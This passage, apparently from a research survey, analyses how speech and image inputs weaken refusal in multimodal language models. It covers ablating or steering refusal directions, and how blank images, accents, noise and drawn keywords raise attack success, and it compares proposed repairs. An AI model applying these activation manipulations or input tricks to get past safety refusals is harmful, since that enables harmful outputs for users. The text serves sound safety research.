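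Foo and Lee suggest the overlap occurs because the model may turn speech into something like an internal transcript and then apply its text safety to that. Every clip in their main set is a word-for-word reading of a typed prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the model recognises harm in the speech itself or only in the transcribed words. The paraphrased clips described earlier show that the overlap doesn't depend on identical wording, but they were also written sentences read aloud. An internal transcript would be enough for the model to recognise a plainly spoken harmful request, but not harm conveyed only by tone.

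### When the margin falls but the answer doesn't change

Foo and Lee then checked whether a lower margin led the models to write harmful answers. They had each model write a full reply and judged it with a trained classifier.

| Model | Harmful speech refused | Average margin | Change after ablation (layer) | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 (16) | 75% |
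| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 (18) | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 (20) | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 (20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 (20) | 0% |

Part of the explanation may be that some models start with a much larger margin. Subtracting the change from the average leaves a negative margin in the first three models and a positive one in Ultravox (5.43) and DeSTA2.5 (2.15), so refusal should still be the more likely opening in those two. This estimate is rough because the two columns come from separate runs, and it does not explain why DeSTA2.5 changed fewer answers than Ultravox despite having less margin left.

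The first word also predicts the full reply less reliably when the margin is close to 0. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the judgement of the full reply for 97% of items with a margin above 3 or below −3, but for only 70% of the ablated replies, most of which had margins near 0. A model can open with a compliant word and still not give a harmful answer.

Qwen2.5-Omni refused 100% of spoken harmful requests and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%, although both use the same text backbone, Qwen2.5-7B. So what developers do after attaching the audio parts must matter a great deal. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral also failed Foo and Lee's requirement that a model refuse at least 70% of harmful requests and answer at least 80% of harmless ones. Foo and Lee derived the direction for Audio Flamingo 3 from only the 41 prompts the model refused and tested it on those same prompts, so its effect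 is not comparable with those of the other models' directions.

The method requires a model that already refuses, so Foo and Lee could demonstrate shared machinery for text and speech only where refusal of speech works reasonably well. They did not run the ablation on LLaMA-Omni, which mostly fails to refuse harmful speech. Adding a direction fitted on text to LLaMA-Omni's activations for harmful speech would test whether it can still refuse spoken requests when the signal is strong enough.

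### Can speech activations steer a model towards refusal?

Lin and colleagues seem to disagree with Foo and Lee. They argue that speech activations are a poor basis for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They used Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, another open audio model, and paired each harmful question with a similarly worded harmless one. For example, they paired a question about making a fake bank statement with one about obtaining an official statement. The wording within these pairs matches more closely than in Foo and Lee's templates.

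Lin and colleagues used t-SNE to plot Qwen2-Audio's activations at the last input token. Typed harmful and harmless questions overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, while spoken harmful and harmless questions were separate from the early layers onwards. The researchers concluded from this that harmful and harmless speech share no region of activation space through which steering could move a request. They suggest this is because a 32-layer audio encoder has already processed the speech heavily before it reaches the backbone.

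They then fitted two directions on spoken requests and added each one while the models wrote their replies. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model and requests | No steering | Benign minus harmful | Refused minus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, FigStep questions | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, SORRY-Bench | 27.5% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio, AdvBench | 2.9% | 26.4% | 23.5% |
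| Qwen2-Audio, altered audio | 48.8% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Kimi-Audio, FigStep questions | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-Audio, SORRY-Bench | 12.5% | 55.0% | 21.6% |
| Kimi-Audio, AdvBench | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-Audio, altered audio | 17.0% | 43.5% | 24.0% |

The increase in the benign-minus-harmful column is expected if the speech direction worked. Arditi and colleagues made text models refuse by adding the harmful-minus-benign direction. Lin and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so adding their direction should make the later layers process a harmful request as harmless, and the model should then answer it. Foo and Lee's experiment with harmless speech is consistent with this, since adding the harmful-minus-benign direction raised the refusal margin.

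Kimi-Audio's results suggest that Lin and colleagues are wrong to describe both directions as noise. Their balanced score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it does not refuse. On the AdvBench pairs, adding the benign-minus-harmful direction raised Kimi-Audio's score from 60.8% to 81.3%, even though the model gave more harmful answers. The gain must have come mostly from refusing fewer harmless requests. A direction that makes all requests look more harmless would have this effect, but noise probably would not.

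The refused-minus-answered results are harder to explain, because adding that direction should increase refusals. One possible problem is that Lin and colleagues identify refusals by searching for stock phrases, including "avoid" and "It's important to note". On the FigStep questions without steering, the search counted 62.0% of Qwen2-Audio's replies as refusals, while a trained judge counted 51.6% as harmful answers, so at least 13.6% must have counted as both. If the same search sorted the requests used to fit the direction, about a fifth or more of the "refused" group may have been harmful answers. That would make the direction represent refusal less accurately, but it should not raise harmful answers from 51.6% to 90.8%. The speech activations of the two groups must also differ in some way other than refusal, and the direction captured that difference.

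The plot is weaker evidence. Clearly separate groups can still be steered, since one group's average can be subtracted from the other's whether or not they overlap. Foo and Lee found harmful and harmless speech almost perfectly separable at layers where ablation had a large effect. A t-SNE plot also distorts the distances between groups, so it can't show how far a request would have to move.

The two studies agree that a direction fitted on text can work on speech. Foo and Lee show this by ablation, and Lin and colleagues build their repair on a direction derived from a typed refusal sentence. Their results differ for directions fitted on speech. Foo and Lee lowered refusals, as expected, by removing these directions from Qwen2.5-Omni, but Lin and colleagues did not increase refusals by adding them to Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. Adding the harmful-minus-benign speech direction to Qwen2-Audio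 would be the most direct way to find out whether the models differ or the sign of the direction was the problem.

### Voice, accent and background sound

Foo and Lee used only synthetic speech, although the contrast between layer 16 and the projector also appeared with three further synthetic voices. Peng and colleagues provide some reassurance about real speakers. Six volunteers, a man and a woman from each of three backgrounds (Chinese, Indian and white American), recorded all 246 requests. The 12 models gave harmful answers to 21.5% of these, compared with 22.1% for the standard synthetic voice. (That baseline is slightly higher than the 21.5% in their main comparison because they give two different figures for GLM-4-Voice.)

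Accent and gender also made little difference on average. The rate was 22.1% for a British accent, 23.8% for an Australian accent and 24.5% for an Indian accent, and male and female voices differed by 0.1 points. Accent had a larger effect on some models. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% with the standard voice to about 40% with each of the three accents, and SALMONN's fell from 38.6% to 19.1% with the British accent.

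Changing the language had a larger effect. Across nine other languages, the average fell to between 6.5% for Russian and 18.9% for Chinese. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had little non-English training data, so many may not have understood the request. Qwen2-Audio's rate instead rose from 7.3% in English to 27.2% in Portuguese.

Tone is less well studied, and Peng and colleagues say their benchmark does not fully cover emotional speech. Feng and colleagues cite other work that found moderately expressed emotion led to more harmful answers, as could changing the speaker's apparent age or gender. In their own test, which varied language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate together, 45.8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 7.1% for plain speech.

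That increase overstates the effect of voice, because a request counted as successful if any one of several versions drew a harmful answer. If each version independently had the same 7.1% chance as plain speech, eight or nine versions would be enough to reach 45.8%. Versions of the same request are not independent, so voice probably does matter, but how much it matters and which feature is responsible cannot be determined from this test.

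Sound other than speech also has a measurable effect. Feng and colleagues applied the same method to changes in the recording, such as added noise, echo and altered speed, and 22.3% of requests succeeded. Peng and colleagues changed the pitch, speed, volume or accent of their clips or added background noise. The rate of harmful answers averaged 54.2%, but was only 5.7% for GPT-4o-Audio and 9.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures pool all the changes, so they don't show how much of the effect came from background noise.

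In all of these tests, the harm is in the words, and the other sounds only accompany them. None of the studies pairs a recording without speech, such as the sound of a weapon being assembled, with a typed question about how to do what is heard. That would be the audio equivalent of a harmful photograph with a neutral question.

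## How does adding an image move a harmful request's activations?

Adding an image to a request moves its activations far from those of the same request in text. In LLaVA-1.5 and similar models from 2023, part of this movement is towards the activations of benign requests, and even a blank image causes some of it. Harmful requests also seem to move further than benign ones, which narrows the gap between the two. Three newer models show a related pattern, but in those models it is hard to separate the size of the movement from the kind of input that causes it.

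### Replacing each image with a caption

Zou and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B each request in two versions, one with an image and one with a caption in its place. The 160 harmful requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs a neutral typed question with an image that makes the request harmful. Each harmful request had three possible images: a generated picture, the harmful words drawn as text, or both. The researchers took the 160 benign requests from LLaVA's training conversations and made matching image versions of them. They trained a linear probe at each layer on four-fifths of the requests and tested it on the rest.

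The caption-trained probe's accuracy fell from about 90% on captions to about 60% on images, and a probe trained on images reached only about 65%. The test set contained only 64 different requests, so these figures could be off by 3 to 6 percentage points. The difference between 60% and 65% therefore means little, but the drop from 90% is far too large to be noise.

The models wrote their own captions, so they had already extracted from the image any harm the probe found in a caption, and the encoder cannot have lost all of it. But the models also had the request in their input while writing the captions. They could apparently describe the danger when asked for a caption, yet their activations showed much less sign of it when they were about to answer the question.

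The 90% figure may be too high because the harmful and benign requests came from different datasets, and a probe can do well by learning each dataset's topics and style. LLaVA-1.5 had also probably been trained on the benign conversations. The image versions had similar differences, since many of the harmful pictures came from an image generator, but the probe still did poorly on them.

### Does the movement point towards benign requests?

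Zou and colleagues next measured the direction in which images move harmful requests. They computed two vectors at each layer:

m = μ(harmful, with image) − μ(harmful, with caption)

s = μ(benign, with caption) − μ(harmful, with caption)

One way to measure how an image moves a harmful request's activations is to compare two directions. The first is the activation shift caused by using an image instead of a caption. The second points from harmful text to benign text, the reverse of the harmful-minus-benign direction. The cosine between them is close to 1 if images move harmful requests straight towards benign ones, and close to 0 if they move them in an unrelated direction.

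For the harmful requests that the models answered, the cosine between the shift and the benign direction was above 0.7. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along that direction, which is about half or more. For the harmful requests that the models refused, the cosine was below 0.2, a share of less than 4%. Zou and colleagues conclude that images make a model perceive harmful requests as safer than they are, which they call safety perception distortion.

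The plot of cosine against attack success has only four points, so the evidence for a correlation is weaker than it looks. Two of the points are the answered and refused requests, whose attack success rates are 100% and 0% by definition. A third is the full set of harmful requests, whose average shift is a blend of the other two. Only the fourth point, for blank images, is a separate test.

Sorting the requests by outcome also makes the result partly circular. The researchers read activations at the last input token, where requests that a model is about to answer should look more like benign ones, whether or not the model has recognised the harm. The cosine also ignores the size of a shift, so a tiny shift towards benign requests scores as high as a large one.

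*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* measures how far adding an image moves each request's activations along the direction from refused to jailbroken requests. Jailbroken requests moved significantly further than refused ones, and benign requests hardly moved, but the paper grouped the harmful requests by whether the model refused them.

The type of image also matters. Zou and colleagues published LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rates for each category of MM-SafetyBench. The table shows averages over the eight categories they drew their harmful requests from.

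| Form of the request | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Typed question that names the harm | 22% |
| Neutral question with a generated picture | 18% |
| Neutral question with the harmful words drawn in an image | 53% |
| Neutral question with both | 53% |

Drawn words more than doubled the attack success rate, while generated pictures did not raise it overall. The activation analysis pools all three image types, so it cannot show whether pictures alone shift activations as much as drawn words do. The typed question is worded differently in the first row than in the others, which may account for part of the difference. The scoring is based on stock refusal phrases, so a harmless description of a picture counts as a successful attack.

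### What a blank image does

A blank image adds no information to a request, so any change it causes must come from the presence of an image. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, which all have a Vicuna backbone. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests paired with harmless pictures that aren't needed to answer them. The table shows the share of requests that received an unsafe reply.

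| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Typed request and a typed caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Typed request and the original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Typed request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Typed request and a picture obscured by noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |

The content of the picture made almost no difference. A typed caption, which carries much of the same content, added less than four points.

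The size of the effect depends on the requests and the scoring. *VLM-GUARD* (2025), which has the same lead author as Liu and colleagues' study, tested 100 other harmful requests on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that a blank image raised the attack success rate from 15% to 34%. The judge in Liu and colleagues' study equated safe replies with refusals, so it may have counted some harmless replies as unsafe. Blank images made less difference to typed requests already written to evade refusal, raising the unsafe rate on one such set by 11 to 14 points in Liu and colleagues' three models and the attack success rate on another from 42% to 46% in *VLM-GUARD*.

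Zou and colleagues linked the blank-image effect to activations by adding a blank image to the caption version of each harmful request. This is a cleaner comparison than swapping images for captions because the wording is identical with and without the image. Adding the image shifted the activations in a direction that had a positive cosine with the direction towards benign text, and some of the attacks succeeded.

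Any image may act as a cue to answer, because LLaVA learned to handle images from ordinary questions with helpful answers. Another possibility is that adding 576 vectors of any kind weakens refusal, which could be tested with an equally long stretch of meaningless typed text.

The image's effect on refusal seems to have largely disappeared in newer models. Li and colleagues tested ten more recent models, which on average refused harmful typed requests slightly more often when an ordinary photograph came with them. The image may still shift the models' activations.

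### Offset and shrinkage

Liu and colleagues plotted the last-layer activations of their five kinds of input using principal component analysis. Inputs with any image, including a blank one, formed a group clearly separate from text-only inputs in all three models. They describe the change with a formula that amounts to an offset:

h(x, image) = h*(x, image) + α [h(x, blank) − h(x)].

Here h* is the activation the model would have if it used the picture's content without the presence of an image disturbing its activations. The term in brackets is the displacement a blank image causes, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that displacement present.

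The plots support a displacement, but they cannot show whether harmful and benign requests move together, because both datasets contain only harmful requests. With only harmful requests, an offset and shrinkage can look almost the same, as in the two-number example above.

*VLM-GUARD* compares harmful and harmless "how to" questions of nearly equal length, with and without a blank image. The two groups' activations were largely distinct without the image, but the distinction blurred when it was added. The typed words stayed the same and the image was blank, so neither captions nor picture content can explain the change. This suggests that adding an image shrinks the separation between harmful and harmless requests, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot whose main axes may mostly reflect whether an image is present.

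Zou and colleagues' probe results allow a rough estimate of how far images move the average scores of harmful and benign requests. The estimate assumes that the caption-trained probe's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for every group, and that the probe is right 90% of the time on both harmful and benign captions. With images, about 95% of benign requests and 70% of harmful ones fell on the "safe" side of the boundary. These percentages give each group's average score in standard deviations from the boundary, with positive scores meaning "harmful".

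| | With captions | With images | Movement towards "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests | −1.28 | −1.64 | 0.36 |
| Harmful requests | 1.28 | −0.52 | 1.80 |
| Gap between them | 2.56 | 1.12 | |

The harmful requests move five times as far as the benign ones, whereas a pure offset would move both groups by the same amount. A shared offset could account for about 0.36 of the harmful requests' movement, and the remaining 1.44 narrows the gap between the groups to 44% of its size with captions. The best boundary along this axis would be about 71% accurate, which is close to the 65% that the image-trained probe achieved, given the small test set. The published percentages are approximate, and the spread of scores may also differ between images and captions, but the results are still hard to explain by an offset alone.

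*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* reports near-zero movement for benign requests, which is consistent with this, although it measures movement along a different direction.

### Drift in three newer models

Guo and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which accept text, images, audio and video. They described each request by two numbers at each layer:

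φ_r(x) = h(x) · r,  φ_g(x) = h(x) · g.

The vector r is the refused-minus-answered direction, which they fitted on 520 harmful typed requests from AdvBench. The vector g, which they call the drift direction, is the displacement described earlier, the average shift away from text with the part along r removed, so it is at right angles to r. A high φ_r means a request looks like one the model would refuse, and a high φ_g means it has moved far from text.

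Refused and answered requests lined up broadly along r for every kind of input, consistent with the high cosines between the directions fitted on each kind. The kinds of input differed mainly along g. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, image-only requests had moved furthest along g, and each kind of input had its own range of drift whether or not the model refused.

To measure how well r still separates refused requests from answered ones, Guo and colleagues defined conditional refusal separability. They take all the harmful requests whose drift falls within a certain window and compute a silhouette score from their φ_r values. For each request i, let a_i be its average distance from the other requests with the same outcome, and b_i its average distance from requests with the opposite outcome. The score for that request is

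s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i),

and the separability is the average of s_i over the window. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that refused and answered requests form two tight, distant groups, and a value near 0 means that they overlap.

Suppose three answered requests have φ_r values of 1, 2 and 3, and three refused ones have values of 8, 9 and 10. The separability is 0.81. If the refused requests move to 3, 4 and 5, the separability falls to 0.22. Adding the same number to all six values would not change the separability, because it depends only on the distances between requests.

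Separability therefore cannot detect an offset along the refusal direction. It falls when refused and answered requests move closer together relative to their scatter. In all three models, separability fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased, which Guo and colleagues call "Safety Geometry Collapse". The fall in separability is evidence of shrinkage, but only in the gap between the two groups.

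The separability score could also fall because it measures only differences along r, which came from text, and image requests might separate along a slightly different direction. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the score comes from layer 35 of 36. That is so close to the output that refused and answered requests should still differ somewhere in the activations, even if they no longer differ much along r. The high cosines at the final layer are evidence against a large change of direction but do not rule out a small one.

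The drift cannot directly lower the score, because moving a request at right angles to r does not change its φ_r at that layer. Something that accompanies the drift must lower it, such as the way earlier layers process requests that have moved away from text.

### Alternative explanations for the correlations

Drift and the kind of input are closely tied in Guo and colleagues' data. If images drift more than speech, a curve of attack success against drift mostly compares images with speech. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, 83.8% of harmful image requests drew a harmful answer, compared with 20.8% of spoken ones. Images and speech differ in many ways besides drift, including how easily the model can read the request and how much safety training the developers gave it on each. Plotting separability against drift for image requests alone would show whether drift matters beyond the kind of input.

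The curves are also smooth partly because neighbouring windows along the drift axis overlap heavily. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, each window is 200 units wide and starts 20 units after the last, so adjacent windows overlap by 90%. The separability and attack success curves also depend on the same division of requests into refused and answered.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) compares models rather than inputs, and reports that models with a larger gap between their image and text vectors were more likely to answer harmful requests. The gap appeared during the first stage of image training and persisted through later fine-tuning. It may not be the cause, because the models also differ in their backbones and training data, and a developer who trains a model more thoroughly might improve both its alignment of images with text and its safety.

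The image vectors might also fail to encode the harm in the first place. *Risk Awareness Injection* built a set of directions from unsafe keywords in six risk categories and measured how closely Qwen2-VL's image vectors aligned with them at each layer. This alignment differed between successful and failed attacks, and the paper's explanation for the missed refusals is that the image vectors lie too far from unsafe concepts. That would weaken the harm signal at the last token even if images caused no general shift in activations. It could explain much of the effect of harmful pictures, but not the effect of blank images, which have no harmful content to encode.

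Changing the activations directly gives better evidence of causation. Liu and colleagues corrected for the blank-image displacement in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reduced its unsafe replies to VLSafe requests with their original pictures from 61.5% to 5.4% or less. Guo and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of g at every layer, which generally lowered attack success in their three models. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, the subtraction also made refused and answered requests easier to separate. Strong corrections damaged the models' general abilities, while mild ones sometimes improved them.

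Guo and colleagues argue that because g is at right angles to r, the subtraction does not simply push requests towards refusal. It can still move activations in later layers towards refusal. Although the subtracted vector is the same for every request, harmful requests in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B moved towards refusal much more than benign ones did. The harmful requests that the model had originally answered also moved more than those it had refused. So the later layers must still have distinguished harmful requests from benign ones, and ReGap, Guo and colleagues' proposed repair, uses this difference to set how strongly it corrects each input.

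## When a model answers a harmful request with an image, has it missed the harm?

When the typed words state the harm, older image-and-text models probably recognise it and answer anyway. When only the image shows the harm, the evidence leans towards these models missing at least part of it as they answer, even though they can often identify it if asked. Neither conclusion is firm, because most studies read activations at a position where recognising harm and deciding to refuse are mixed together.

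### Two accounts of the same failure

Zou and colleagues argue for the missed-harm account, in which the model answers because the image makes it misjudge the request as safe. They start from the finding that the backbone can tell harmful typed requests from benign ones and refuses the harmful ones. Adding an image moves activations towards those of benign text, most directly for the requests that the model answers.

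*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei et al., 2026) argues for a "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse" hypothesis, in which the model recognises the harm but still answers. The paper first examines requests whose typed text states the harm. Even when the model answers these requests, their activations differ from those of benign requests, and the answers often contain warnings. Wei and colleagues infer that the model still recognises the harm when an image is present. In their view, the image moves the request from a region of activation space where the model refuses to one where it answers.

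Both accounts agree that images shift activations, that part of the shift is associated with harmful answers, and that removing that part restores some refusals. They disagree about whether the model has lost the harm signal itself or only its connection to refusal. Reconnecting the signal to refusal would be enough if the signal survives, but impossible if it is gone. Evidence from text models fits either account, since Zhao and colleagues found that these models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

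### Three groups of activations

Wei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. Their 7,290 harmful inputs came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, which together contain 2,430 typed requests, each paired separately with three images: a generated picture, the harmful keywords drawn as text, and a combination of the two. The benign inputs were 3,000 exchanges from LLaVA's training data. The researchers sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered, then compared activations at the last input token.

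They first applied principal component analysis at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The main axis separated benign inputs from all harmful ones, including those the model answered. The next axis separated refused requests from answered ones. If the image had made the answered harmful requests look benign, they should have fallen among the benign inputs on the main axis.

Wei and colleagues then checked the result in the full activation space. Answered requests clustered tightly around their average, while refused and benign requests lay much further away from it. A linear probe trained to sort inputs into the three groups had near-perfect F1 scores in the middle and deep layers. F1 combines the share of a group's members that the probe finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and its maximum is 1. The other two models gave similar results.

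Either account would predict the separation between refused and answered requests, since the last input token largely reflects what the model is about to do. The separation between benign and harmful requests is more important, but the choice of data may exaggerate it. As in Zou and colleagues' tests, the two groups came from different collections, so a probe could separate them by topic, phrasing or image style. *VLM-GUARD* used more closely matched questions, and adding a blank image made the two groups harder to tell apart. The harm in that test was in the typed text, as it was for Wei and colleagues, so an image may weaken recognition even of explicit requests.

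A probe's success is also weak evidence that the model uses the information. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of skipping some of a text model's layers to save computation, a probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. The failure Wei and colleagues describe can therefore happen, at least with text, and they need more than a readable signal to show that the model treats the request as harmful.

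### What warnings in an answer show

Warnings are appealing evidence that a model recognised the harm because they are part of what the model does. Wei and colleagues found them in a substantial share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers on HADES, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K, including when the typed question was neutral.

The researchers counted a reply as containing a warning if it included any of 20 words or phrases. Some, such as "illegal" and "unethical", usually signal a warning, but others, including "please note that", "it is essential to" and "it's important to note", are common in chat-model replies on any subject. In the full reply that Wei and colleagues publish as an example, "it is essential to" appears twice, once to urge ethical use and once in advice on avoiding detection. The count therefore probably includes replies that contain no warning. Counting the same phrases in answers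 to benign requests would give a baseline, and a judge that reads the whole reply would be better.

Even a real warning may not show that the model recognised the harm at the start if it comes late in the response. In the published example, the clearest warning comes at the end, after a list of harmful steps. By then the model is processing its own harmful text as well as the user's request, and it could recognise harm in that text that it missed in the image.

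*HARC* (2026) suggests a way to investigate this. It fits harmfulness and refusal directions in text models on the tokens of the reply as well as those of the request, on the hypothesis that a model may go on recognising harm while it writes, even after an attack has got past its initial refusal. Measuring such a signal from the first word of an answer to an image request would show whether it was present from the start or grew as the harmful text accumulated. The timing matters less when the user types the harmful request outright, because the model has those words from the beginning.

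### Measuring the push towards an answer

An image changes many things about a request's activations, including information about colour, objects and layout. To isolate the part connected with answering, Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction at each layer. It is the average activation for harmful requests that the model answers minus the average for those it refuses, scaled to length one:

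d = (μ(answered) − μ(refused)) / ‖μ(answered) − μ(refused)‖.

This is the refused-minus-answered direction with its sign reversed, fitted on requests with images. They then take the total shift caused by adding an image to the typed text T, and project it onto d:

Δh(x) = h(image, T) − h(T),  s(x) = Δh(x) · d.

A large positive s means the image has moved the request towards the answered group. Dividing s by the length of Δh gives the cosine between the image's shift and the jailbreak direction, which ranges from −1 to 1. If an image moves a request by 10 units, with a component of 3 along d, the cosine is 0.3.

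Harmful requests that the model answered tended to score above 0.3, and benign requests below 0.1. At 0.3, only 9% of the shift's squared length lies along the jailbreak direction, so most of the image's effect on the activation has little to do with refusal. The low scores for benign requests fit either account, because the model would have answered those requests anyway and there was no refusal for the image to overcome.

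The direction is fairly stable. Wei and colleagues computed it separately for nine combinations of dataset and image type in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and at layer 19 every pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. A direction estimated from one category of harm in HADES, such as violence, also worked on the other four, so the direction probably doesn't mostly represent a topic.

The shift along d grew with the amount of harmful detail in the image. Wei and colleagues obscured generated pictures with four levels of noise, from 25% to 100%, and found that clearer pictures produced a larger shift and more harmful answers. Adding drawn keywords to the pictures increased both further.

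Images more closely related to the typed request also produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. HADES has five generated images for each request, and the researchers used CLIP to rank them by similarity to the request. Each rank contained the same requests, so differences in wording cannot explain the result.

These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a blank image increased unsafe replies almost as much as the original picture. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' pictures were harmless and irrelevant to the requests, whereas the HADES pictures illustrate what the user is asking for. Any image can weaken refusal in these models, and a relevant one seems to weaken it further.

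More visible harm leads to less refusal, which is odd because a model that perceives more danger should be more cautious. One explanation is that a relevant picture gives the model something to talk about, so it treats a forbidden request as an ordinary question about an image. In the example reply, LLaVA-1.5-7B describes the person and the laptop in the picture while explaining how to break into a device. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B also often referred to the image before complying with requests that it refused as text. They suggest that the image changes the framing of the request, which fits the failed-refusal account better than the idea that the model failed to read the typed words.

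Shifting a model's activations along the jailbreak direction, d, also changes its behaviour. Wei and colleagues took harmful image requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and pushed their activations along d. A push half as large as the average shift in successful attacks turned 67.7% of the refusals into harmful answers, and a full-sized push turned 79.9%. Pushes of the same size in a random direction turned at most 1.6%. Removing the component along d had the opposite effect, and their repair, JRS-Rem, is based on this.

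This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the model refuses. But the experiment measured only how many harmful answers the model gave, so it doesn't show whether the model still recognised the harm after the push. An image that made a request look safe would also move the model from refusal to compliance, and the jailbreak direction could capture part of that change. Asking the model whether the request was harmful, before and after the push, would help show whether it missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway.

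### The objection to neutral questions

Wei and colleagues say that the missed-harm account rests on poor data, because the studies behind it mostly used implicitly harmful requests. To make these, they point out, researchers have to rewrite the typed question to remove the harm, so the model may comply because of the new wording rather than the image. Wei and colleagues add that a picture can show a bomb but can hardly convey fraud, a privacy violation or economic harm by itself. A model that answers a request of this second kind may not have had enough information to tell what the user wanted.

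The wording problem applies to comparisons between a harmful typed question and a neutral question with an image. It doesn't apply to the main activation experiment by Zou and colleagues. They kept the neutral question the same and only replaced the image with a caption, so any effect of the question's wording was present in both versions.

Ambiguous pictures could explain some of Zou and colleagues' results, but probably not all of them. Three of their eight categories are the ones that Wei and colleagues consider hard to draw, but only a third of their harmful images were generated pictures without text. The rest included the harmful keywords in writing, so the model did not have to guess the subject from a scene.

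Zou and colleagues also tested recognition more directly. They asked each model to answer yes or no to whether a request was "harmful, unsafe and unethical". The models were less accurate on requests with images than on text-only ones. When the researchers removed the part of the image's shift that lay along their harmful-benign direction, accuracy rose to about the text level. In Zhao and colleagues' text models, changing the harmfulness signal altered judgements of this kind, while changing the refusal signal mostly did not. If image-and-text models work the same way, images had weakened the harm signal itself. On three benign datasets, the correction raised the share that the models wrongly called unsafe by at most 1.6 percentage points, which suggests that it did not improve accuracy simply by making them say "yes" more often.

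Wei and colleagues used explicit requests, which limits what their result can show. The harm is stated in the typed words, and the backbone learned to recognise such words during its safety training. The model still registers the harm when an image is present, so the image does not stop it from recognising harm in the text. This doesn't show that the model would have recognised the harm from the image.

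Their tests on implicitly harmful requests don't fill this gap. They used only the combined images, which contain both a picture and the drawn keywords, because they considered pictures alone too ambiguous. The jailbreak direction still separated refused from answered requests in these tests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers. But a model can recognize the harm by reading the keywords, and separating refusals from answers is different from detecting harm.

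The same tests can still be used to compare stated and unstated harm. The table shows how often each model, without any repair, gave a harmful answer when the image combined a picture with keywords.

| Model | HADES, harm typed | HADES, neutral question | MM-SafetyBench, harm typed | MM-SafetyBench, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 67.0% | 81.4% | 67.2% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% | 66.8% | 73.1% | 62.3% |
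| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% | 67.7% | 73.1% | 47.7% |

In five of the six comparisons, the models gave harmful answers more often when the user stated the harm in text. If they were answering mainly because they had missed the harm, stating it should have made them refuse more often. Part of the difference may arise because the models answer neutral questions more vaguely, and the judges would be less likely to count vague answers as harmful. The exception is InternVL-Chat-19B on HADES, where stating the harm in text cut the rate of harmful answers by more than half.

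Newer models behave differently. On average, Li and colleagues' ten models refused harmful pictures much more often when the typed question stated the harm.

### When models can name the harm and still answer

The strongest evidence that models fail to refuse when the harm is implicit comes from video. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open video models on 5,020 harmful videos, pairing each video with either a harmful question or a harmless-looking question on the same subject. The models gave harmful answers to 35.8% of the harmful questions and refused 53.1%. They gave harmful answers to 48.3% of the harmless-looking questions and refused only 14.2%.

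The researchers then tested whether the models understood the videos. When asked for labels such as the setting, the number of people and whether a weapon was visible, the models were right 91% of the time on average. This is evidence of competent vision, but it is little evidence that the models recognized harm. In a more relevant test on 300 videos, the researchers compared each model's account of the harmful intent with a reference explanation. The accounts matched fully or partly in 89.9% of cases, ranging from 82.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 95.7% for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

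These two results can be combined if the 300 videos are typical of the rest. Even if every video whose intent a model failed to identify drew a harmful answer, those videos would make up about 10% of all videos and roughly a fifth of the harmful answers. The models must then have been able to identify the intent of the other four-fifths, at least in part, when asked, so failure to recognize the content can't be the main reason for the harmful answers.

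But Zhang and colleagues measured understanding in separate runs, by prompting for it directly. A model that can explain what is wrong with a video when asked may not notice the problem while answering a harmless-looking question about it. Qu and colleagues found a related gap between recognising an unsafe concept in an image and judging the image unsafe.

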